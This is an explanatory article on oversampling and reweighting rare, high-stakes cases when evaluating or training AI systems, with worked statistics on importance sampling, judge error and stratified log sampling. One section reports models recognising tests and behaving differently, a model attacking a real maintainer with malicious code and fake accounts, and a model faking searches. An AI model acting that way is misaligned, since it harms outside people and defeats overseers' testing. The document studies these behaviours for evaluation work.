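# Oversampling rare, high-stakes inputs in AI training and evaluation without distorting the result

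## Why rare, high-stakes inputs need oversampling

Oversampling means drawing some kinds of case into a sample more often than they occur in ordinary use. People who test or train AI systems do this because the cases that worry them most often rarely appear in an ordinary sample. For example, a chatbot might give out instructions for making a poison, or a coding agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) might delete a company's database. A sample packed with such cases no longer resembles real use, so a plain average over it is a poor measure of how the system behaves there. Importance sampling, the standard statistical correction, divides the weight of each oversampled case by the factor that raised its share.

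### The arithmetic of rarity

If a system fails once in every million uses, a test of 10,000 randomly chosen uses has a (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99%, chance of finding no failures. Over a billion uses, the same system will fail about a thousand times. If each failure costs $10 million, failures add an average of $10 to the cost of every use, which is more than most chatbot exchanges are worth.

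Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day, as *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, which yield one harmful output a day on average. The chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%. The approximation in the paper's footnote would put it at 100%, but it works only when the expected number of harmful outputs is well below one. For agents, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) considers a failure rate of one in a billion. With perhaps a billion people running agents at once, even that rate produces many failures,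 including irreversible actions such as payments.

A system can also look safe on one attempt at a question and fail on a later one, because language models choose their words partly at random. Angell and colleagues gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, with no wording designed to get around safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful reply. After 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0% had drawn at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Part of the rise may be false alarms from the program that judged the answers, since even a very low false-alarm rate will produce a few over 10,000 tries. Still, a test that asks each question once or twice will miss most failures this rare.

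A run of tests without a failure gives some information about the true failure rate. If that rate is μ, then n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − μ)^n. This probability is 5% when μ is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. So when n tests show no failure, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use the rule when claiming series of endoscopic operations without a single death. They credit the formula to Hanley and restrict it to n above 30.

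After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. That is three hundred times the true rate in the example and would allow 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure, and a system whose true rate is one in a million would get through them all only one time in twenty. Measuring the rate takes even more tests. A count of k failures has a random error of about the square root of k, so an estimate accurate to within about 10% needs around 100 failures, which at this rate means 100 million tests.

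Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, show how much plain random sampling can detect when the sample is large. Their team at OpenAI draws real ChatGPT conversations uniformly at random, has an unreleased model write the next reply, and counts the misbehaviour. This works for failures that occur some tens of times in 100,000 replies. For new kinds of misbehaviour, about 700,000 sampled conversations gave them a detection threshold of roughly 0.003%, or one in 35,000. The rule of three would give a threshold nearer one in 230,000. Theirs is higher because they assumed that their audit would notice a new type only once it had appeared ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten such types at once. They concede that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of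 one million (the chance that it would is about 10%). They leave skewing the sample towards misbehaviour, and correcting for the bias, to future versions.

### Weighting the sample back

Developers have long used skewed samples, which are easy to make. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, for instance, consist of prompts from real traffic that had already made a model misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared results on these prompts with what happened after release. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate on challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1% to 2.9%, while the rate of that misbehaviour in real traffic fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies. Prompts chosen for difficulty are expected to overestimate the real rate, and these did so by a factor of about 84 for the older model and about 182 for the newer one, but the direction of change was also wrong.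 Among the cases in which the real rate had changed by at least half, the direction was right in 7 of 13.

Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. Yang and colleagues point out that finding such an input does not establish how often the failure happens. To estimate the failure rate from a skewed sample, a tester has to know how skewed the sample is.

Let x stand for one case, meaning an input together with the system's output. Write p(x) for how often x occurs in real use (the deployment distribution) and q(x) for how often the tester's procedure draws it (the proposal distribution). Let f(x) be the quantity to average; if f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, its average under p is the failure rate. The importance weight of a case is w(x) = p(x)/q(x). Then:

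average of f under p = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · f(x)

= Σ q(x) · w(x) f(x) = average of w·f under q.

The first line multiplies and divides by q(x), and the second replaces the ratio p(x)/q(x) with w(x). The tester draws cases from q, multiplies each case's f by its w, and averages the products. Naive sampling, which draws from p and counts failures, is the special case where every weight equals 1.

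Suppose an assistant fails only on requests to delete files, which make up one request in 10,000, and it mishandles 1% of them. Its overall failure rate is one in a million. A sample of 10,000 requests drawn at random from real use will contain about one deletion request and almost certainly no failures. If half of the 10,000 are instead drawn from deletion requests, the tester will see about 50 failures. Without weighting, the failure rate would appear to be 0.5%. But each deletion request is now 5,000 times as likely to be drawn as in real use, so each failure should count as 1/5,000. The weighted failures add up to 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 draws gives the correct rate of one in a million. Random sampling from real use would need about 50 million draws to find as many failures. The weights depend on knowing that deletion requests make up one in 10,000 real requests, and any error in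 that figure causes a proportional error in the estimate.

The weighted mean is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the true value over many runs, but it can still be far off in any single run. Naive sampling is also unbiased, yet with 10,000 draws and a true rate of one in a million, about 99 runs in 100 give an estimate of zero, and nearly all the others give one in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high. Importance sampling can be far more accurate than this or considerably less accurate, depending on how much the weights vary.

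The derivation also requires q(x) to be above zero wherever p(x)f(x) is not zero, which is usually called the support condition. Otherwise the sum under q lacks some of the terms in the sum under p. Angell and colleagues state a stricter version, in which q must be above zero wherever p is. A tester can satisfy it without knowing where the failures lie. The weaker condition is enough for estimating a failure rate, so a proposal may skip harmless cases as long as it can produce every kind of failure. If the tester had drawn only deletion requests, and the assistant had also mishandled some payments, the estimate would have left out the payments, and further draws from the same proposal would never have exposed the gap.

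### Christiano's proposal

In an essay called "Thoughts on reward engineering", the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested that an AI system's overseer should oversample rare, high-stakes inputs in training. Rohin Shah (2019) summarised the essay in *Alignment Newsletter #43*. The essay is about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial from numerical rewards, and the overseer is the person or team who decides what reward each action deserves. Christiano discusses six difficulties in choosing those rewards. The fourth, "Widely varying reward", concerns decisions whose stakes differ enormously. For example, a user might pay one cent to have one decision go the right way and $10,000 for another.

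Learning is difficult when low-stakes decisions are far more common than high-stakes ones. If the two are about equally common, the learner can mostly ignore the low-stakes decisions. Christiano gives the example of a power law with exponent 1, under which decisions ten times as important are ten times as rare. Decisions at each scale then matter about equally in total, so a good learner has to do well on all of them. He proposes oversampling high-stakes decisions during training and scaling down their rewards by the same factor. This keeps rewards similar in size across episodes, so an ordinary learning algorithm can handle them, and in Shah's summary it preserves the overall "meaning" of the reward function.

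Suppose one decision in 100,000 is worth $10,000 and every other decision is worth one cent, using Christiano's two prices. The large decisions contribute 10 cents to the average ($10,000 divided by 100,000) and the small ones just under 1 cent, for a total of about 11 cents. A training batch of 1,000 decisions sampled at these frequencies has about a 1% chance of containing a large one. On average, the learner therefore goes through 99 batches of one-cent decisions before it gets a reward a million times larger. Sampling large and small decisions equally would put 500 large ones in every batch.

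| Decision | Share in deployment (p) | Share in training (q) | Weight (w) | Original reward | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.00002 | $10,000 | 20 cents |
| Small | 99,999 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | about 2 | 1 cent | about 2 cents |

The average is half of 20 cents plus half of 2 cents, which is 11 cents again. The ratio between the two rewards has dropped from a million to ten, and a batch now contains about 500 decisions of each kind.

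Christiano does not claim that oversampling solves the extreme case, where very high-stakes decisions come up very rarely. The learner then has few real examples, and drawing them more often adds no new ones. Treating decisions at all scales as a single problem may help if what the system learns on small decisions carries over to large ones, but he thinks it cannot deal with the whole difficulty. He expects overseers to fall back on simulated situations for these rare decisions, and says he does not think anyone really knows how to handle them yet.

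### Knowing where the stakes are

Shah raised a more basic objection in the same newsletter, that it seems hard to oversample high-stakes decisions without knowing which decisions those might be. The worked example assumes that somebody can sort the decisions into two groups before the learner faces them. Shah tentatively suggested waiting until a very large reward turns up, then lowering it and sampling that decision more often from then on, but he did not yet see how to make this work. One obstacle is that the first large reward has to turn up by chance, which takes about 100,000 decisions on average at a rate of one in 100,000. If the stakes are large losses rather than large rewards, the first one observed may be the accident that the training was supposed to prevent.

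The objection limits the identity's usefulness more than its validity. The identity holds for any proposal that meets the support condition, even one based on a poor guess about where the stakes lie. Suppose the overseer's sorting flags six in ten large decisions, with no false alarms, and half of the training draws come from the flagged pile. Each flagged decision now carries a weighted reward of 12 cents. The missed ones stay among the small decisions, and the learner sees one in every 500,000 draws, at a weighted reward of $20,000. The average is still 11 cents. But for the four in ten large decisions that were missed, the learner is slightly worse off than without oversampling, because they appear half as often and their weighted reward is twice as large. How well oversampling works in practice therefore depends mostly on the quality of the guess.

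### A correct estimate and an undistorted objective

The same identity serves two aims that are easily confused. A tester wants to estimate how often a finished system fails in deployment. Here f marks failures, the system stays fixed during testing, and the weights work if the estimate is close to the true rate. A developer who trains on oversampled cases wants a better system, one that still trades off large decisions against small ones as deployment requires. Here f is the reward, or the loss that training is meant to reduce, and the weights are applied in each update to the system. Achieving one aim doesn't guarantee the other, since measuring the failure rate accurately doesn't make the system safer, and training can make failures rarer without revealing how rare they have become.

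Leaving out the weights also does different harm in the two cases. The tester in the deletion example would report a rate 5,000 times too high, but might at least find the figure suspicious. In Christiano's setting, the large decisions account for about 91% of the total reward in deployment. If training samples large and small decisions equally but keeps the original rewards, the large ones account for 99.9999%, so the learner has almost no incentive to do the everyday work well. An overseer may want catastrophes to count for more than the average harm they cause. The overseer can make that judgment explicit by raising the penalty in f, while keeping the weights at p/q.

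## Defining the deployment distribution and the failure

A failure rate averages over both the inputs that reach a system and the outputs that the system gives to each of them. Write c for an input, meaning everything the model reads before it acts, and y for the output that follows, so that a case x is the pair (c, y). The rate a tester wants is then

μ = Σ_c p(c) Σ_y p(y|c) f(c, y).

Here p(c) is the share of real use that consists of input c, and p(y|c) is how often the system responds to c with y. As before, f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Putting a measure of harm h, such as dollars lost, in place of f gives the average harm per use:

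H = Σ_c p(c) Σ_y p(y|c) h(c, y).

The same failures can rank in opposite orders by μ and by H. Suppose an assistant pays out a wrong refund once in 10,000 uses, at a cost of $1, and wipes a database once in 10 million uses, at a cost of $1 million. The wrong refunds make up 99.9% of μ, while the database wipes make up 99.9% of H. A tester who oversamples whatever produces the most failures will therefore learn mostly about refunds and little about database wipes.

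Seemingly minor choices, such as the unit of counting and the cut-off for failure, also change the failure rate. Williams and colleagues count failures per reply. If each conversation has 20 replies, a rate of one in 100,000 replies is about one in 5,000 conversations. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores harm in five steps from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as failures. A cut-off of 0.5 would give a different μ.

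### Random inputs and random outputs

The inner sum, r(c) = Σ_y p(y|c) f(c, y), is the failure rate on a single input. A tester can use it to predict how often the model will fail if people send that exact request many times. The average of r(c) over real inputs is μ, which a developer can multiply by the number of requests per day to estimate daily failures.

Two assistants can have the same μ but need different fixes. Suppose one leaks a password every time it gets a certain request, which makes up one in 10,000 requests. The other has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking on every request. Blocking the bad request fixes the first assistant but not the second. Someone who sends an ordinary request 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting a leak from the second assistant and no chance from the first.

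The two questions also need different samples. A tester estimating μ by naive sampling with a fixed number of draws gets the best estimate by taking one output from each of many inputs, because repeated outputs from one input provide no information about the others. A tester estimating r(c) has to take every draw from c. Model rankings can depend on which question the tester asks. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but the order reversed after 1,000 tries per request. Rewording a request can change its failure rate a great deal, so c has to mean the exact text and not the topic.

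The importance weight splits along the same line:

w(c, y) = [p(c)/q(c)] × [p(y|c)/q(y|c)].

A tester with full access to a language model can compute the output ratio exactly. The model assigns a probability to each word it might write next, and multiplying the probabilities of the words it did write gives p(y|c). For an agent, y also contains replies from tools and websites. The probabilities of these replies are unknown, but they cancel in the ratio if the agent works in the same environment under p and q. The input ratio is harder to compute because no such calculation gives the probability that a user will type a particular request.

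### Where the input frequencies come from

Developers can take p(c) from logs, as Williams and colleagues did in their simulation, which used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations recorded between August 2025 and March 2026. Across 60 pairs of a misbehaviour and a model release, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. In the 13 cases where a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12, compared with 7 for the deliberately difficult prompts. A stronger baseline than those prompts was to assume that each misbehaviour would stay as common as under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories but no more accurate on average.

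The worst prediction concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To separate the sources of error, the team also ran GPT-5.4 on its own later traffic. Most of the large errors remained, which points to differences between the test environment and the real product as the main cause, rather than unrepresentative inputs. With a perfect environment, their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error was therefore mostly in p(y|c), which a tester might assume is correct because they are running the model due for release.

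Logs also cover only the traffic recorded in them. Williams and colleagues excluded traffic from business customers, programmers who call the model directly, the coding product Codex, and users who had not agreed to the use of their data, as well as conversations with attached files, so their p is the distribution of the remaining traffic.

Outside researchers rarely have logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models answer about 100,000 of its conversations and compared the failure rates in 19 categories with those in real traffic. Ninety-five percent of the predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. Errors in the six categories most closely tied to agents were about 37 times as large as those in the other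 categories. This is unsurprising, since two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages.

Inputs can also come from a simulated user, a second language model that plays the customer or colleague and can create situations that no log yet contains. But how often it creates them depends on its instructions, so a simulated user supplies a q and leaves p unknown. A tester can instead specify the inputs formally, for instance with a program that fills a template from lists of file names with stated probabilities. Then p(c) and the input ratio are known exactly. This is the best setting for checking whether an estimation method works, although the resulting failure rate applies to real users only to the extent that the program's inputs resemble theirs.

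### Missing inputs and changing use

If an input appears in none of these sources, its estimated p is zero, and so is its weight. Even if the tester thinks of the input independently, draws it a thousand times and sees the system fail every time, the estimate will not change, because each failure has a weight of zero.

The tester can estimate how common the missing inputs could be. By the rule of three, a type of request absent from 1.3 million randomly drawn conversations probably makes up less than 2.3 in a million, but all the missing types together may make up far more. By the Good–Turing estimate, their combined share is roughly the number of types seen exactly once divided by the sample size. If 13,000 types appeared once each in the 1.3 million conversations, about 1% of traffic would consist of types the sample lacks. Neither estimate covers requests that the log excludes by design,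 such as those with attached files, or requests that users will make only once a new model can handle them. Williams and colleagues concede that even a skewed and corrected sample could miss risks from these future requests.

Old weights also become wrong when usage changes. In the deletion example, each failure counted as 1/5,000, a weight that assumed one deletion in every 10,000 real requests. Suppose the assistant gains access to shared folders and deletion requests rise to one in 2,000. The old weights still give a failure rate of one in a million, but the true rate is now five in a million. The tester does not need to repeat the test, because the inputs were drawn from q, which has not changed. Counting each failure as 1/1,000 corrects the estimate, provided that the assistant and the mix of deletion requests have stayed the same.

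How quickly weights go stale is uncertain. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than between models, though changes to the system's instructions during the period make this comparison less reliable. They had sampled from a long window and later thought the most recent traffic might have been better. Age alone did less damage than one might expect, as predictions from recent traffic missed the real rates by an average factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for predictions from WildChat.

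### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

Often a tester has a sample of real inputs and a sample from the proposal but no formula for p/q. A classifier trained to tell the two samples apart can supply the ratio. Suppose it sees n_p real inputs and n_q proposal inputs, and let s(c) be the probability it gives that c is real. If these probabilities are accurate, the odds satisfy

s(c)/(1 − s(c)) = n_p p(c) / (n_q q(c)),

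and therefore

p(c)/q(c) = (n_q/n_p) × s(c)/(1 − s(c)).

If the classifier gets the odds wrong by a factor e(c), the weight is wrong by the same factor. As the number of draws grows, the estimate converges to μ times the average of e(c) over the failures that occur in deployment, so errors on inputs that never cause failures don't affect the limit.

Standard classifier metrics barely reflect the errors that matter here. With samples of equal size, the correct s for a deletion request in the original example is about 0.0002. A classifier that outputs 0.0004 doubles the estimated failure rate, but its accuracy stays the same. The classifier also has little to learn from, since 10,000 logged requests contain about one deletion, so the ratio is least certain for the inputs that the tester chose to oversample.

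If a classifier can always tell the two samples apart, they have no inputs in common and no weighting can connect them. A classifier that cannot tell them apart is more encouraging, but the samples may still differ in rare cases. Williams and colleagues tested a simulation of this kind on coding sessions of OpenAI staff, using a language model to generate the tools' replies. A discriminator built on GPT-5.4 was given one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. At first it wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool replies and read-only network services. A flaw that affected one session in 100,000 would leave that score unchanged.

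If the tester can only say that every weight is right to within a factor Γ, the failure rate still has bounds. No term in the sum is negative, so

μ̂/Γ ≤ μ ≤ Γ·μ̂,

where μ̂ is the weighted estimate, before allowing for sampling error. To allow for it, the tester divides the lower end of the confidence interval by Γ and multiplies the upper end by it. Inputs missing from the proposal add at most their share of traffic, reached if every one of them causes a failure. An estimate of one in a million with Γ = 3, and missing inputs of at most 2.3 in a million, puts the true rate between 0.33 and 5.3 in a million. That is enough to approve a system if the limit is ten in a million, and leaves the matter open if the limit is two.

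### When the system can recognise a test

Reweighting corrects how often each input appears, but it assumes that the system responds to an input in a test as it would in deployment. Let p(c) be the share of deployment inputs that are c, and let r_test(c) and r(c) be the failure rates on c in the test and in deployment. Even with exact weights, the estimate converges to Σ p(c) r_test(c), which can differ from the deployment failure rate, Σ p(c) r(c).

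A model whose whole input is the same text in testing and real use must respond with the same probabilities in both. But a test may contain cues that real use lacks, such as an exam-like layout or an unusually tidy file system. The model then receives a different input, even though the tester regards the request as the same. Real inputs lack the cue, so they have a q of zero, and the support condition fails without anyone noticing.

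Williams and colleagues measured how obvious the cues are. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. Separately, they searched its reasoning for remarks about an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as intended, or about the people and programs overseeing it.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
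|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding test) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that recognition. But suppose a model took 98.9% of test inputs and 5.4% of real inputs to be tests, never failed on those, and was equally likely to fail on any other input. The test would then show a failure rate about 1/86 of the real one. In the simulated deployment, the same assumption would make almost no difference.

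The simulated figures may overstate how well the method works, because in this comparison GPT-5.2 continued conversations from its own deployment. Before a release, a new model has to continue conversations that an older model began. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that this leaves a detectable trace. They had 12 models sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. The chance that a model gave a random test transcript a higher score than a random real one ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest model in each developer's family did best. Which model had written a real transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the scores. Regenerating as many as the last nine messages did not remove the effect.

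In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told that they were in deployment still gave a probability of 15% to 55% that they were in a test, and contexts in the style of AI researchers raised it further. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six of the open models it examined internally distinguished tests from deployment. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

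A model that believes everything is a test can also behave worse. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model attacked a real software project by submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, the model called its targets "personas".

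*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute's researchers then replayed that session with simulated tools. They cut it off just before the malicious submission and edited the model's summary of its work so far, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person who wasn't part of the exercise. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack was out of scope and would do harm. But with all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Asking a model about an action is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it takes the action.

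They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 8% or fewer. Three later Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer, but the researchers would not attribute the drop to better alignment, because those models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra's rate may instead be biased upward, since it stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. Reweighting the 100 exercises could not remove either bias. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has remarked that its surroundings are simulated. That seems right, given an incident in which a model thought real people were simulated.

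### When the judge is wrong

So far f has been treated as known, but in practice a judge, usually another language model at this scale, decides which outputs are failures. Suppose the true failure rate is 3 in 100,000 and the judge catches every failure but also flags 0.1% of harmless outputs. The measured failure rate will be about 0.103%, and 97% of the flagged outputs will be harmless. In a subset where 2% of outputs are real failures, about 95% of the same judge's flags will be correct.

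Oversampling does not solve the problem. Most alarms in the oversampled subset are correct, but the weights restore ordinary traffic to its full share, along with its false alarms. If the subset makes up one in 1,000 real uses, the weighted rate over the subset and everything else is again 0.103%. Leaving out everything else would remove most of the false alarms, but it would also miss the one failure in three that occurs outside the subset.

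When failures are rare, false alarms distort the reported rate far more than misses do. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) gives the relative error of the reported rate as approximately a/θ − (1 − s + a), where θ is the true rate, a the false-alarm rate and s the share of failures that the judge catches. In the example, a/θ is about 33, while missing a fifth of all failures would subtract only 0.2. For half of the judge's alarms to be right, s/a must be at least (1 − θ)/θ, according to a formula in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a study of predicting violence. This minimum is 99 when one case in 100 is a failure and about 33,000 when 3 in 100,000 are.

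The standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, starts from the fact that the reported rate R combines real catches and false alarms:

R = sθ + a(1 − θ), so θ = (R − a)/(s − a).

Putting in R = 0.103%, s = 1 and a = 0.1% gives back 0.003%. The difficulty is that a has to be known extremely well. If the tester believes it to be 0.09%, the corrected rate comes out more than four times too high, and a belief of 0.11% makes it negative. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval that allows for this uncertainty. Its standard error is approximately

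√[ R(1 − R)/n + (1 − θ)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − a),

where n is the number of test cases, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless cases and failures that people have labelled to measure the judge's errors. With 100,000 test cases and 10,000 labelled harmless ones, the standard error in the example is 0.033%, eleven times the rate itself. Ten million of each would still leave it at about half the rate.

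Checking the alarms by hand takes much less work. A sample of 100,000 ordinary outputs produces about 103 alarms, which a person can read in a day or two, and discarding the false ones removes the main error. In a weighted sample, the tester counts only the confirmed failures, each with its own weight. Williams and colleagues' comparison of forecasts with real traffic is no substitute for this check, because the same automated graders scored both and would have made similar mistakes on each. They measured a calculator-hacking rate of 35.2 per 100,000 replies, and a false-alarm rate of only 0.01% would account for 10 of those.

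A judge's error rates can also differ between models and between kinds of input, so rates measured on one sample may be wrong for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a language model grade two other models' answers to biology questions. The judge's s − a, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. A tester who oversamples dangerous requests could make the same mistake by measuring the judge's error rates on those requests and applying them to ordinary ones.

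Hand-checking alarms doesn't find the failures that raised no alarm. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer-transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. On one set of conversations, the judge reported no failures. When R is zero, the correction returns zero or a negative number whatever the judge's sensitivity. To learn what such a judge misses, people have to label some of the outputs it passed.

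## Sampling logged traffic by estimated risk

A developer with a log of real conversations already has inputs and outputs in their natural proportions. The scarce resource is judging, because a careful reader or an expensive model can get through only a small fraction of the log. A cheap classifier can help to choose which conversations to judge. The simplest full procedure has five steps:

1. Run the classifier on every conversation in the log to get a risk score for each.
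2. Convert each score into a chance of selection, π, which rises with the score and is never zero.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each conversation, and select the conversation if the number is below its π.
4. Have the judge decide which of the selected conversations are failures.
5. Add up 1/π over the failures and divide by N, the number of conversations in the log.

The result is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which Horvitz and Thompson (1952) introduced in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*:

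μ̂ = (1/N) Σ f_i/π_i, summed over the selected conversations.

Conversation i is included in the sum with probability π_i and, if included, contributes f_i/π_i. Its average contribution is f_i, the same as if the judge read the whole log, so the estimate is unbiased even if the scores are poor. This is importance sampling in different notation. Each logged conversation has p = 1/N, and with n draws its π is about nq, so 1/(Nπ) is about w/n.

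The score affects only a conversation's chance of selection, not how it is judged. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of online conversations, similarly recommends using a language model to help choose which comments people label, and using those labels to determine the result. Any error by the judge is multiplied by the conversation's weight, so a false alarm distorts the result most when the conversation has a low score and therefore a large weight.

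### A worked example with two groups

Testers often simplify the procedure by using stratified sampling, in which they sort the log into a few groups, or strata, and draw a fixed number of conversations at random from each. If group h makes up a share W_h of the log, and the judge finds k_h failures among n_h conversations from it, the estimated failure rate for the log is Σ W_h k_h/n_h. This equals the Horvitz–Thompson estimate with π set to the fraction of each group that the tester samples.

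Suppose a log has 10 million conversations and the classifier flags 10,000 of them.

| Group | Conversations | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |
| Unflagged | 9,990,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 100 |
| All | 10,000,000 | 3 in 100,000 | about 300 |

The tester can label 4,000 inputs. With naive sampling, the standard error is √(0.00003/4,000), or 8.7 in 100,000, which is nearly three times the failure rate. About 89% of such samples contain no failures.

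Now suppose the tester takes 2,000 conversations from each group. The flagged sample will contain about 40 failures, which contribute 2 in 100,000 to the estimate, give or take 0.3. The unflagged sample will contain 0.02 failures on average. In about 98% of runs it contains none, and the tester reports a rate of about 2 in 100,000. In the remaining runs it usually contains one. That failure represents 4,995 conversations, so the estimate jumps to roughly 52 in 100,000. The estimator is unbiased because its average over many runs is the true rate of 3 in 100,000, but nearly every run gives an estimate that is too low.

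A typical run has no failures in the unflagged sample, which hides the problem. The usual formula then estimates no variation in that group and gives a standard error of 0.3 in 100,000, although the true standard error is 7.1 in 100,000. The rule of three better reflects the uncertainty in the unflagged group. By that rule, no failures in 2,000 labels is compatible with a rate of up to 150 in 100,000.

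### Neyman's allocation rule

Allocating labels in proportion to W_hσ_h, rather than evenly, minimizes the variance of the stratified estimate, Σ W_h²σ_h²/n_h. Here σ_h is the standard deviation of f within group h, which equals √(θ_h(1 − θ_h)) if the group's failure rate is θ_h. One more label in group h reduces the variance by about W_h²σ_h²/n_h². If this reduction is larger in one group than in another, moving labels to that group lowers the variance, so at the optimum the reductions are equal and n_h is proportional to W_hσ_h. Jerzy Neyman published this rule in 1934.

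| Group | Share (W) | Standard deviation (σ) | W × σ | Labels out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.00014 | 170 |
| Unflagged | 0.999 | 0.0032 | 0.0032 | 3,830 |

About 96% of the labels go to the unflagged group, even though a label there is 2,000 times less likely to reveal a failure. The flagged conversations are still oversampled. Each is about 44 times as likely to be selected as an unflagged one, compared with 999 times under the even split.

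Neyman's rule lowers the standard error from 7.1 to 5.2 per 100,000, which is still larger than the rate being measured. The rule minimises the average squared error, but 4,000 labels are too few to reliably include a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations, and about 96% of runs still find none in the unflagged group. Finding ten unflagged failures would take about a million labels.

For rare failures, σ is close to the square root of the failure rate, so the chance of selection should rise with the square root of the risk. A conversation that is 100 times as risky should be 10 times as likely to be selected. Sampling in direct proportion to risk may seem more natural, but it gains nothing. Let g_i be the true probability that a conversation with a given score is a failure, and set q_i = p_i g_i/μ. Each failure then has weight μ/g_i, and the average squared contribution of a draw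 is

Σ q_i g_i (μ/g_i)² = μ Σ p_i = μ.

Naive sampling gives the same μ and therefore the same variance. In the example, proportional sampling would use two-thirds of the labels on flagged conversations, and the standard error would again be 8.7 in 100,000.

Neyman's rule also requires knowing the failure rate in each group, which is what the tester is trying to find out. If an earlier sample found no failures among unflagged conversations, using a rate of zero would leave that group with no labels. A cautious guess, such as an upper limit on the rate from the earlier sample, avoids this.

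### Why recall matters more than precision

A classifier's precision is the share of its flags that are real failures, and its recall is the share of real failures that it flags. In the example, precision is 2% and recall is two-thirds. The next table compares this classifier with two improved versions, using Neyman's rule to allocate 4,000 labels in each case.

| Classifier | Flagged | Precision | Recall | Standard error (per 100,000) |
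|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | 2% | 67% | 5.2 |
| More precise | 1,000 | 20% | 67% | 5.1 |
| Higher recall | 100,000 | 0.3% | 99% | 1.7 |

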